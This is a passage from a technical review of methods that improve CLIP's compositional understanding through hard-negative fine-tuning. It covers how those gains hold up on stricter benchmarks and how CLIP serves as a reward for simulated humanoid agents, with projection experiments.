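Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller released versions, for five passes over COCO on a single GPU. They also trained a control on COCO without the hard negatives.

| Test (% correct) | CLIP | COCO, no hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
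| Word order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| ImageNet classification | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Right caption ranked first, Flickr30k | 78 | 83 | 79 |

In the control, ordinary training on good COCO captions without hard negatives made the model about ten points worse at recognising word order on both sets, so the gains come from the hard negatives and not from COCO. The paper's text gives the improvement on relations as 63% to 81%, which is the gain over the control; the gain over CLIP itself is 22 points.

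Accuracy on blocks rose from 52% to 86% for "on" and from 43% to 75% for "on top of". But it stayed at 50% for "to the left of" and "to the right of", and fell from 64% to 43% for "under" and from 56% to 29% for "behind". A model that had learned to read spatial relations from the picture should not get "on" right and "under" wrong. This doesn't show in the overall average, which weights all 48 relations equally even though left and right alone make up almost two thirds of the cases.

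### Adding wrong images

TripletCLIP uses each generated image as a training example with its own caption. If x and y are the original image and caption, and x′ and y′ the altered ones, the first part of the loss trains the model to match x with y better than with y′, and the second trains it to match x′ with y′ better than with y. The first part alone teaches the model that "blue horse" does not fit a brown horse, and the second also shows it what a blue horse looks like.

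Patel and colleagues tested each ingredient on models they trained from scratch. They scored the models on SugarCrepe, where random guessing gets 50%. For each COCO photograph, the model must choose between the correct caption and one that adds, replaces or swaps a detail.

| Training | SugarCrepe (%) | Retrieval (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten captions only | 54.09 | 8.19 | 3.79 |
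| With wrong images | 56.28 | 9.20 | 4.48 |
| With wrong captions | 61.69 | 8.36 | 3.84 |
| With both, as in TripletCLIP | 63.49 | 16.42 | 7.31 |

Wrong captions account for most of the gain in composition. Adding the generated images raises the composition score by another 1.8 points and roughly doubles the other two scores, probably because each image also provides a new correct pair. All these models are very weak, as the ImageNet column shows, so the comparison is better evidence of the relative effects of the captions and images than of how much a strong model would gain.

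TripletCLIP's loss trains the caption test on both images of a pair, but it never compares x and x′ against the same caption. By the earlier algebra, a model that passes the test on both images ranks them correctly once we subtract the swapped caption's score, but its plain cosine reward can still rank them wrongly.

Training on the image comparison has had mixed results. When Patel and colleagues used wrong images as the only hard negatives, composition hardly improved, and they suggest that low-level detail makes the images difficult to learn from. Wang and colleagues blame poor control over what the generator draws. They use edited pairs and include both directions in the loss, so each caption also has to match its own image better than the edited one. They report substantial gains on a test made of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse. A reward needs this comparison between images for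 the same caption, and edited pictures of the same scene are much closer to what an agent produces than two unrelated drawings.

### Protecting general ability

A caption and its swapped version start with almost the same embedding, so pushing the swapped version away from the image also disturbs the original caption's embedding and much of what CLIP learned in its original training. *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (Oh et al., 2024) introduces FSC-CLIP, which changes the loss in three ways to limit this damage.

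The first change adds a second hard-negative loss that compares words with image patches instead of comparing whole-caption and whole-image embeddings. For each word in the caption, the loss takes a weighted average of the image's patches, giving the most weight to those most similar to the word. It then adds up how well each word matches its average.

The second is focal weighting, which multiplies the loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the model assigns to the true caption. In the worked example, this cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.023 when a swapped caption scores 0.01 below the true one, and from 0.049 to 0.0001 when it scores 0.03 below. The weighting therefore concentrates training on captions the model still confuses.

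The third is label smoothing, which changes the target for the true caption from 1 to 0.985 and the target for each of its three wrong versions from 0 to 0.005. At a temperature of 0.01, smoothing alone stops the loss from rewarding a similarity gap between the true caption and each wrong one wider than about 0.053.

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100,000 web images with machine-written captions, which took less than an hour on one GPU. The composition column below averages 11 benchmarks, most of them caption tests, and the classification column averages 21 tasks.

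| Hard-negative loss | Composition | Classification | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 46.1 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| Whole embeddings | 54.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 | 53.7 |
| Parts | 51.7 | 55.7 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Both | 54.4 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| Whole embeddings, with focal weighting and smoothing | 52.8 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Both, with focal weighting and smoothing (FSC-CLIP) | 53.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

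Training with the standard loss raises composition scores by 8 points but lowers caption retrieval scores by almost 13. FSC-CLIP keeps nearly all of the improvement in composition and recovers most of the drop in retrieval. On SugarCrepe alone, its score rose from 73.1% to 82.6%. Most of the retrieval recovery comes from focal weighting and smoothing, since adding the comparison of parts changes little.

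Two further safeguards limit how far the weights can move. One trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This raised FSC-CLIP's composition score to 54.2 and its classification score to 55.9. The other averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. An intermediate mixture scored about 50 on composition and 58 on classification, slightly above the original CLIP.

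Retrieval scores can drop much more without such measures. DAC, an earlier method that trains on long captions from a language model, reached 54.7 on composition in the same comparison, but its score for finding the caption fell from 60.0 to 36.9.

### Joined images and several true captions

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) introduces CLIC, a method that places two random images side by side and joins the first sentences of their captions. It then creates a hard negative by swapping a word from one sentence with a word of the same grammatical class from the other, so that the joined caption is wrong. A million images give about a trillion ordered pairs, so the method is unlikely to run out of new examples.

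Each joined image also has four true captions. The first is the joined pair of sentences, the second is the same pair in reverse order, and the other two use later sentences from the original captions. The loss contrasts each true caption separately with the wrong one. Another term in the loss pulls the first two captions' embeddings together, because reversing the sentences doesn't change what they describe. Every second training step is ordinary CLIP training on single images, which keeps the model from becoming too specialized in joined images.

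Without the extra true captions, a model can learn to reject any caption that departs from the usual wording. SugarCrepe++ tests for this by adding a second true caption with different wording. A model must score both true captions above the wrong one, which random guessing achieves a third of the time. In Peleg and colleagues' ablation, training on joined images with a hard negative improved the SugarCrepe score but not the SugarCrepe++ score. The SugarCrepe++ score rose once they added the other true captions and the term that pulls embeddings together.

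The comparison covers released models, all based on CLIP ViT-B/32, tested under the same conditions. The version of CLIC shown here was trained on about a million images from RedCaps, a collection of captioned web pictures. The Flickr30k columns give the percentage of searches with a correct result in the top five.

| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped | SugarCrepe++, swapped | ImageNet | Flickr30k, captions | Flickr30k, images |
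|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 62.7 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 95.1 | 83.5 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 76.5 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 96.4 | 91.7 |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0 | 69.6 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| CLIC | 84.8 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 |

Models improve most on the kind of error they trained on. NegCLIP, which trained on swaps, gains 14 points on swapped captions and 5 on replaced ones. TripletCLIP, which trained on rewrites that mostly replace details, has the highest score on replacements but the lowest of the three fine-tuned models on swaps. The swap column is the relevant one for the two stacks of blocks. NegCLIP also has an advantage there because it trained on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's photographs.

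CLIC loses the least accuracy on ImageNet, at one percentage point. The losses for NegCLIP and TripletCLIP are less certain. Pham and colleagues measured the same 63.3% for CLIP, but only 55.7% for NegCLIP and 45.9% for TripletCLIP. The two papers may have tested different copies of the weights.

The method also improved CLIPS, a larger relative of CLIP and a stronger starting model. Its score on the swaps in SugarCrepe++ rose from 60.6% to 75.1%, while its ImageNet score fell from 78.4% to 77.2%. The additional training used 850,000 examples, compared with 13 billion in its original training.

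CLIC trains only the text encoder, which Peleg and colleagues found worked better than training both encoders. In a reward, every image therefore keeps its old embedding. Because the goal sentence is also fixed, the training only replaces one vector g with another. This can help only if the image embeddings already differ between the two arrangements. CLIC's gains are evidence that they often do, at least in photographs, and that CLIP's text encoder was not using those differences.

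### Choosing which word to change

Im and colleagues studied which word to change in a caption to create a hard negative. Replacing an abstract word may barely change the picture, in which case the model learns little from the wrong example. Their procedure, ConcretePlant, looks up each word in a table of human ratings of concreteness, meaning how closely a word is tied to things people can perceive. It picks one of the most concrete words while keeping a balance between objects, attributes and relations. A language model replaces the word, and an image generator alters the picture to match.

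Negatives that change a very concrete word are easier than usual for a pretrained model, but they were better for training. A strong encoder picked the right image for a caption 51% of the time when the changed word was very concrete, and 40% when it was not. With the ordinary loss, CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on COCO scored 81.7% on SugarCrepe when the changed words were very concrete, 78.3% when they were random and 78.0% when they were less concrete. Apparently, a hard negative has to be worded like the true caption but describe a visibly different picture.

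The complete method, Slipform, adds the margin described earlier and makes it depend on concreteness. The margin is near 2 for the most concrete words, zero at a concreteness rating of 4, and close to −2 for words well below that. Slipform reached 83.0% accuracy on SugarCrepe, compared with 75.4% for CLIP and 82.5% for NegCLIP in the same evaluation. On SugarCrepe++, it reached 66.2%, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and 62.8% for NegCLIP.

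Most of the gain seems to come from the margin. With the margin, less concrete words gave 82.9% on SugarCrepe, almost the same as the full method. A fixed margin of 1 with concrete words gave 82.3%, so adjusting the margin for each word adds little.

The average over several general-ability tasks was 40.8, above CLIP's 38.5 but below the 42.2 reached using the less concrete words with the ordinary loss. For classification, Im and colleagues trained a new classifier on the image features. The ImageNet score stayed at 43.1%, which shows that training did not damage those features. This test does not measure how well the model still matches pictures to class names, which is where the other methods got worse.

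### Reaching similar scores without hard negatives

C²LIP, a method from Pham and colleagues, shortens the true captions. They reject hand-made wrong captions because, they argue, models learn the rules that generated them. A noun phrase such as "a red couch" gives an encoder fewer clues than a long caption does, because many images contain a couch and something red. To identify the images that show a red couch, the model has to connect the colour to the object.

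A parser extracts the noun phrases from each caption, and training adds two losses to the usual contrastive loss. The first pulls the embedding of the whole image toward each noun phrase in its caption and pushes it away from the phrases of other images. The second uses the image patches before the encoder pools them into a single vector. For each phrase, it takes a weighted average of the patches most similar to the phrase's embedding and matches the result to that embedding. This selection adds no parameters and happens only during training. The trained model still encodes images and text separately and compares them with a single cosine similarity, so it could replace CLIP in a reward without any other change.

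Pham and colleagues started from SigLIP ViT-B/16, a stronger model than the CLIP that most of the others used, and trained it on about 3 million web images with improved captions. Their control used the same images and captions with the ordinary loss.

| Test (%) | SigLIP | Control | C²LIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, added | 86.5 | 87.9 | 94.2 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 84.1 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
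| SugarCrepe, swapped | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped | 48.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| COCO retrieval | 78.9 | 80.3 | 82.7 |

C²LIP's final scores are close to those of the hard-negative methods, partly because it starts from a better base model. On swapped captions, it gains 7 points over that model, about half of them from the new losses, while NegCLIP gained 14 over a weaker one. Retrieval also improves with C²LIP, but ImageNet accuracy falls by 2.6 points, so this method also involves a trade-off.

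C²LIP's gain over the control on swaps was also uneven, at 4.6 points when the captions exchanged attributes but only 2.0 when they exchanged objects. This difference follows from what the losses train. The captions "a red block on a blue block" and "a blue block on a red block" both contain the noun phrases "a red block" and "a blue block". Both phrases are true of both images, so neither of the added losses trains the model to record which block is on top. Pham and colleagues leave composition beyond binding attributes to objects for future work.

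## Whether hard-negative gains survive stricter tests

Most of the gains described so far come from tests in which a program or language model wrote the wrong captions. Rewriting a caption often leaves traces in the text that help a model spot the wrong one, so the model can score higher without learning anything about arrangement. On several tests built to block particular shortcuts, the gains of NegCLIP and its successors shrink or disappear.

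### Wrong captions that give themselves away

A reader can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how often text-only models could pick the correct caption. It used two, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that rates its grammar, and each picked the caption it rated higher. These models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks.

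Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, that removes both cues. They instructed ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were sensible and grammatical, and people discarded any that were true of the picture. To even out the remaining bias, they scored both captions of each example with the two text-only models and used the two score differences to place the example in a square grid. They then kept equal numbers of examples from each cell and the cell opposite it, so the more plausible caption is wrong as often as it is right. On the remaining 7,512 examples, the text-only models score 49% to 50%.

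For a fair comparison, they also used the older rule-based method to make wrong captions for the same COCO photographs. The table shows results for swapped captions, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Rule-based swaps (%) | SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO, no hard negatives | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs, hard negatives add 25.5 points on the rule-based swaps and 4.5 on SugarCrepe's swaps. NegCLIP beats the original CLIP by 12 points on SugarCrepe, but ordinary fine-tuning without hard negatives achieves almost two thirds of that gain.

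Hsieh and colleagues also trained a model on captions with "no" or "not" inserted. Its accuracy at rejecting such captions was 99.5%, compared with 61.2% for the control. But it scored within a point of the control on every part of SugarCrepe, so it had apparently learned to detect the inserted words.

A gain of this kind is worthless in a reward. Suppose training has only taught the text encoder to lower the score of odd-sounding sentences, by an amount h(t) that depends on the sentence t and not on the image. The new score is s′(x, t) = s(x, t) − h(t). For a goal sentence g and two images x₁ and x₂,

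s′(x₁, g) − s′(x₂, g) = s(x₁, g) − s(x₂, g)

The penalty cancels when images are compared, so the model passes more caption tests but ranks images exactly as before. A swapped-caption baseline doesn't change this, because the penalties on both captions cancel too.

SugarCrepe's captions also contain a cue to the right answer. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), in *BiVLC*, trained a classifier to tell human-written captions from those written by a language model. Choosing the more human-looking caption, without using the image, gave 74.6% on SugarCrepe, compared with 76.6% for CLIP.

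### Harmless rewordings

A model trained only on wrong rewordings may learn to reject every rewording. CLIC's extra true captions address this risk. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested for this risk in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), using hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true of the image. They added one to each of 56,191 cases from earlier benchmarks.

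About half of the cases are ARO's attribute swaps. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". The others replace a word, so "cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan" in the hard negative and "cutting board near pan" in the hard positive. As in SugarCrepe++, the stricter test requires both true captions to score above the wrong one.

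| Model | Replaced words: original test (%) | Replaced words: stricter test (%) | Swaps: original test (%) | Swaps: stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Kamath and colleagues, with hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |
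| People | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The problem is clearest in DAC-LLM, which trains on language-model captions and hard negatives. Its lead over CLIP on replaced words falls from 26 points to 2 under the stricter test. In 40% of those cases, it ranks one true caption above the wrong one and the other true caption below it, compared with 23% for CLIP. NegCLIP keeps more of its lead, which falls from 10 points to 7 on swaps.

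Kamath and colleagues write that this inconsistency increased after hard-negative training "in almost all cases", but it increased in 10 of their 14 comparisons, and NegCLIP's rate on replaced words fell slightly. Hard-negative training does make models less consistent, but the effect depends a good deal on the training method.

When such a model supplies the reward, two equally accurate goal sentences can produce different results. In the replaced-word cases, DAC-LLM gives the original caption an average score of 0.160, the true rewording 0.131 and the false caption 0.134. A success threshold of 0.15 would therefore accept a typical match under the original wording but reject it under the true rewording.

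A rewording that lowered every image's score equally would leave the ranking of images unchanged and disrupt only such thresholds. If it lowered some scores more than others, "a red block on a blue block" and "a red block on top of a blue block" could rank the two stacks differently, and agents trained on the two captions could learn to build different things. Kamath and colleagues compared captions for one image at a time, so their results don't show which of these happens.

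To fix this, they trained on both true rewordings (hard positives) and false ones (hard negatives). A language model wrote one hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions, and a separate procedure supplied one hard negative. After training on both, the average score was 0.232 for the original caption, 0.231 for the true rewording and 0.220 for the false one. The gap between the true and false rewordings was 0.011, compared with 0.003 for CLIP. The benefit was limited to the kind of rewording in the training data, and a model trained only on replaced words remained inconsistent on swaps.

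### Tests with two images

All of these results come from tests that hold the image fixed and vary the caption. BiVLC also holds the caption fixed and varies the image, which is the comparison a reward depends on. For each wrong caption in SugarCrepe, an image generator produced four pictures. Annotators chose the best one or rejected them all, and in a second round they removed examples in which the new picture also fitted the original caption. The 2,933 remaining examples each contain a photograph, a generated picture and their two captions. The caption test and the image test work as they do on Winoground.

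The table gives the results for swaps, which make up 359 of the examples. All the models started from the same version of CLIP.

| Fine-tuning | Caption test (%) | Image test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| None (CLIP) | 46.5 | 16.2 |
| COCO, no hard negatives | 51.5 | 25.1 |
| COCO with rule-based wrong captions (NegCLIP) | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| COCO with wrong captions from a language model | 54.3 | 25.4 |
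| COCO with wrong captions and generated images | 62.4 | 32.0 |

NegCLIP scores 8 points higher than CLIP on the image test, but fine-tuning on COCO without hard negatives does just as well. With only 359 examples, differences of about a point are too small to be meaningful. On this evidence, hard-negative captions did not improve the ability that a reward needs. Every model trained without wrong images scores at or below chance.

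Training on wrong images as well as wrong captions raised the image-test score to 32.0%, even though Miranda and colleagues estimate that about 61% of those training examples were faulty. The kind of wrong image also matters. A model trained on pictures in which an editing program had replaced objects reached only 17.8% on swaps. A much larger generative model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 66.3%, so machines can do much better on this task. People scored 93% on the image test over the whole benchmark.

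Results for the full benchmark help explain why so many models fail it. CLIP prefers the photograph 69% of the time when given the photograph's caption, and the generated picture 83% of the time when given the generated picture's caption. Generated pictures seem to match captions slightly better in general.

Subtracting the swapped caption's score removes that advantage. By the earlier algebra, the resulting score ranks the images correctly in at least 49% of the swaps for CLIP, 53% for NegCLIP and 67% for the model trained on wrong images. Guessing would get 50% right, so the combination looks promising only for the last model.

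BiVLC also exposes the text shortcut. Miranda and colleagues trained the model in the fifth row on 3.7 million wrong captions that a language model wrote from SugarCrepe's own templates. It scored 93.4% on SugarCrepe, close to human level. On BiVLC's photographs, where a person wrote the true caption, it chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP. On the generated pictures, where the language model's caption is the true one, it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 90% for CLIP, because it had partly learned to reject the language model's captions.

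A photograph and a generated picture differ in many ways besides the swapped detail. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test, BISCOR-CTRL, built from rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The two renders of each scene differ only in the tested attribute, so "a large cube and a small cylinder" becomes "a small cube and a large cylinder" with the same layout and lighting. The test has 1,000 examples each for colour, size, material and quantity, but it doesn't cover which object is on top.

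The comparison below uses accuracy for SugarCrepe, which has only a caption test, and the group score for the other two benchmarks. The group score is the share of examples on which a model passes both tests.

| Model | SugarCrepe swaps, accuracy (%) | BiVLC swaps, group score (%) | BISCOR-CTRL, group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 63.3 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| NegCLIP | 76.6 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
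| TripletCLIP | 71.9 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| FSC-CLIP | 77.6 | 19.2 | 1.2 |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because a high group score is much harder to get, so the differences from CLIP within each column are more informative. NegCLIP gains 13 points on SugarCrepe, 5 on BiVLC and less than half a point on BISCOR-CTRL. FSC-CLIP gains 14 points on SugarCrepe and 6 on BiVLC but loses 0.2 on BISCOR-CTRL. TripletCLIP already falls below CLIP on BiVLC, even though it was trained on generated images.

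The last column is strong evidence that these methods don't carry over from photographs to rendered scenes, but it doesn't show whether they fail on the caption test, the image test or both. Miranda and colleagues report those scores separately only for models without this extra training. On the development examples, CLIP averages about 9% on the caption test and 6% on the image test. A tuned model could improve on one test without raising the group score much.

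### Missing or misaligned information

A new goal vector can help on these scenes only if the image embeddings encode the arrangement. If they encode it in a different direction from the text embeddings, a small correction might be enough.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested each encoder separately for information about which attribute belongs to which object. Using scenes of two objects, they trained a linear classifier for each type of object to predict, for example, the cube's colour from the embedding alone. They tested the classifiers only on pairings of colour and object that were absent from the classifiers' training data. On rendered solids like those in BISCOR-CTRL, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing among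 eight colours. CLIP's cosine similarity between image and caption was higher for the correct caption than for the swapped one only 58% of the time.

A classifier can find patterns that an encoder barely represents, so a control experiment used new encoders trained to register which colours were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's contribution should therefore be measured by its lead over these figures, which is large for images and modest for text.

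Another of their experiments is closer to a reward. A single linear classifier had to detect whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, which means finding a vector whose dot product with the image embedding is high when the red sphere is there. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's comparison with sentences stayed at chance. The sentence embeddings therefore didn't point in the direction that would reveal the difference, even though the image embeddings contained it.

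Koishigarina and colleagues then corrected the direction with LABCLIP, which leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies the text embedding t by a learned matrix A, so the score becomes x·(At). They initialized A as the identity and trained it on captions with swapped attributes. On the rendered solids, accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95%. On SugarCrepe's swaps it rose from 62% to 74%, one point below NegCLIP, although LABCLIP trained 262,000 parameters for that test, compared with NegCLIP's 151 million. LABCLIP did slightly worse than CLIP on ordinary classification.

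In a reward, LABCLIP's matrix A changes only the goal vector, from g to Ag, much as CLIC's training does, so few repairs would take less compute. However, the reported gains come from caption tests and mostly concern colours and other attributes. On a test of spatial relations, LABCLIP only matched CLIP until Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on spatial examples.

Relations may be harder to recover. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of a sentence's meaning survives in CLIP's single text vector. The vector kept 98% of the signal available from the words themselves for colour, but only 52% for spatial relations. The full signal was present at the position of the relation's own words, so the loss happens when the encoder condenses the sentence into one vector. Widening the text encoder from 512 to 768 dimensions did not help. These figures cover only the text encoder,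 and a better goal vector could make up for its losses.

Pham and colleagues take the opposite view and blame pooling, which they say causes a "complete loss" of the links between attributes and nouns. The classifier results show that the loss isn't complete, at least for colours in simple scenes. In scenes with many objects, accuracy from image embeddings fell to about 60%, so crowding destroys some of the information.

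*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues more generally that no embedding space lets cosine similarities handle objects, attribute pairings, spatial relations and negation together, even if perfect encoders could place any image or text anywhere in it. It bases this on the geometric conditions the similarities would have to meet. For example, two different negated concepts would have to be closer to each other than the same two concepts without the negation.

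A reward has to do much less than that. For any two images with different embeddings x₁ and x₂ of length 1, the vector g = x₁ − x₂ gives

x₁·g − x₂·g = ‖x₁ − x₂‖² > 0

so some goal vector always ranks the pair correctly. The impossibility result is about one space that serves every sentence at once. The practical difficulty for a single goal is finding a vector that works for every camera angle and block position the agent might produce, and pooling makes that harder if it leaves the two stacks almost on top of each other.

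Miranda and colleagues compared the two explanations by training a small network to match image patches with words. The network takes CLIP's patch and word embeddings from before pooling and outputs one matching score. It has 13.3 million parameters, about 9% as many as CLIP, and both CLIP encoders stay frozen. As controls, they trained an identical network on only the pooled vectors and fine-tuned CLIP itself in the ordinary way. The table shows group scores after training on COCO without hard negatives.

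| Part trained | BiVLC swaps (%) | BISCOR-CTRL, average (%) | BISCOR-CTRL, colour only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 13.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Both encoders | 20.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Network on pooled vectors | 11.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Network on patches and words | 24.0 | 15.1 | 49.5 |

Learning to match patches with words clearly beats fine-tuning on the rendered scenes, but almost all of the gain is in colour. The network scored 1.6% on size and 0.1% on material, and its average of 15.1% is still below the 16.7% that guessing would give. With Perception Encoder, a newer contrastive model, the same method reached 72.4% on colour and 30.0% on average.

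Adding hard negatives to training raised CLIP's score on BiVLC's swaps from 24.0% to 39.0% but lowered its BISCOR-CTRL score from 15.1% to 13.2%. Perception Encoder's BISCOR-CTRL score also fell, from 30.0% to 24.0%. Miranda and colleagues suspect that noisy negatives teach the network shortcuts that fail on a different kind of image.

The network's failure on pooled vectors seems to conflict with LABCLIP's success on pooled vectors from very similar scenes. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on rendered solids with swapped captions and tested it on new examples of the same kind, with an easier caption test and a larger CLIP model. Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on rendered solids. The results suggest that a pooled image vector does record which object has which colour, but that a correction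 learned from photographs doesn't recover this information from rendered images. Matching patches with words transfers better to rendered images, at least for colour.

A reward could use the matching network with little extra computation, since each frame is compared with only one goal sentence. The reward would no longer be a cosine, so the projection formula would not apply, although the score of a swapped caption could still be subtracted. For stacking, the matching network has the same difficulty as matching crops with phrases, and it would have to learn to use the patches' positions.

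### Hard negatives in generative models

The same doubts apply to generative models, which answer in words about a picture. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) reports training three of them on questions with one correct answer and two closely related wrong ones, repeating each main experiment with three random seeds. On separate questions about spatial relations, asked with the options in both orders, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6.0 for Idefics2. Most of the gain depended on including spatial questions in training. For LLaVA-NeXT, about two thirds of the gain also appeared for direction words that had only been wrong answers in training, so that model had learned more than a list of answers. But the gain was at most about 3 points on true-or-false statements. On the benchmark that supplied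 the training questions, LLaVA-1.5 improved by 2.6 points with the picture and by 5.4 with a blank grey image in its place, so much of what it learned came from the wording. For that model, the parts of the loss that compare right and wrong answers added nothing measurable to training on the right answers alone.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found a similar gap between benchmark scores and what a reward model has learned. They split a set of altered captions into two halves, according to whether CLIP could detect the alteration, and trained a small reward model on each half, both on top of the same frozen generative model. The two models scored about the same on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in how well they recognised descriptions of things that weren't in the picture.

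## Humanoid agents trained with and without baseline projection

The tests so far scored models on pictures researchers chose, but an agent produces its own pictures, and training steers it towards the ones that score highest. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed projection, and their paper is still the main study of it in trained agents, although the paper's best-known results come from agents trained without projection.

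### Eight poses

The agents control a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The standard task is standing up, and its usual reward is based on the height of the body's centre of mass. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced that reward with CLIP's score and also tried seven other poses, none of which had a ready-made reward.

They also changed the images given to CLIP. They recoloured the humanoid and its background to look more realistic and replaced the camera that followed the robot with a fixed one pointing slightly downwards. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the original graphics, 91% with the new textures, and 100% with both the new textures and the new camera. No change to the reward formula made a comparable difference to a trained humanoid.

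Each agent trained for 10 million steps, in 100-step episodes, with settings tuned on the kneeling task. The CLIP model was ViT-bigG-14, the largest publicly available at the time. The prompts were the first that Rocamonde and colleagues tried for each pose.

One author then watched 100 episodes per pose and judged whether the robot had held the pose for about 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. Holding the pose for at least half the episode counted as a success. The criteria were fairly strict. Kneeling required both knees on the floor without losing balance, and hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms.

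| Pose | Goal prompt, after "a humanoid robot" | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100 |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100 |
| Standing up | "standing up" | 100 |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100 |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100 |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64 |
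| Standing on one leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0 |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0 |

All eight results are for α = 0, the plain cosine reward, so they test CLIP as a reward but not projection. They are also best-case results, because Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four random seeds per pose and evaluated only the saved agent with the highest CLIP reward. A score of 100% therefore means that one agent was reliable, and doesn't show how often training produces such an agent. The researchers call their evaluation very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that readers could judge for themselves.

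They suggest that the humanoid failed to stand on one leg because its round feet may make the pose physically impossible. The other two failed poses, crossed arms and hands on hips, look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP cannot tell such similar poses apart. Further work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement. *VLM-RM*, a summary of the project by Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), adds that the robot could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms but could do neither competently. That makes the physical explanation for the one-legged pose more plausible, since holding a pose for 50 steps is much harder than passing through it.

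### Adding projection

In one of two tests of projection on the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the kneeling reward and human labels, using four CLIP models and a range of projection strengths. Projection brought the reward closer to the labels for every model and helped the smaller models most.

Such an improvement might not carry over to an agent. The distance falls as the correlation ρ between reward and labels rises, and Rocamonde and colleagues write ρ in a form equivalent to

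ρ = (σ_label / σ_reward) × (mean reward in goal states − mean reward in other states)

where σ is a standard deviation over the labelled images. Suppose half the images show kneeling, so σ_label is 0.5, and kneeling images score 0.02 higher on average. If σ_reward is also 0.02, then ρ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If projection removes irrelevant variation and σ_reward falls to 0.0125, while the gap between the averages stays the same, then ρ rises to 0.8 and the distance falls to about 0.32. But one odd pose that isn't kneeling could still have the highest score of all, and an agent that could reach that pose would learn it.

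An author labelled the images. They came from agents saved during the training run with the highest reward from the largest CLIP model, so they may include few of the poses that agents trained on a smaller model or a projected reward would find.

In the second test, agents trained on the three poses that had failed, at α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They did about as well at 0.2 as with no projection, and worse at the higher values. By the algebra above, full projection has 36%, 64% and 84% of the weight at these strengths, so even α = 0.2 changed the reward considerably.

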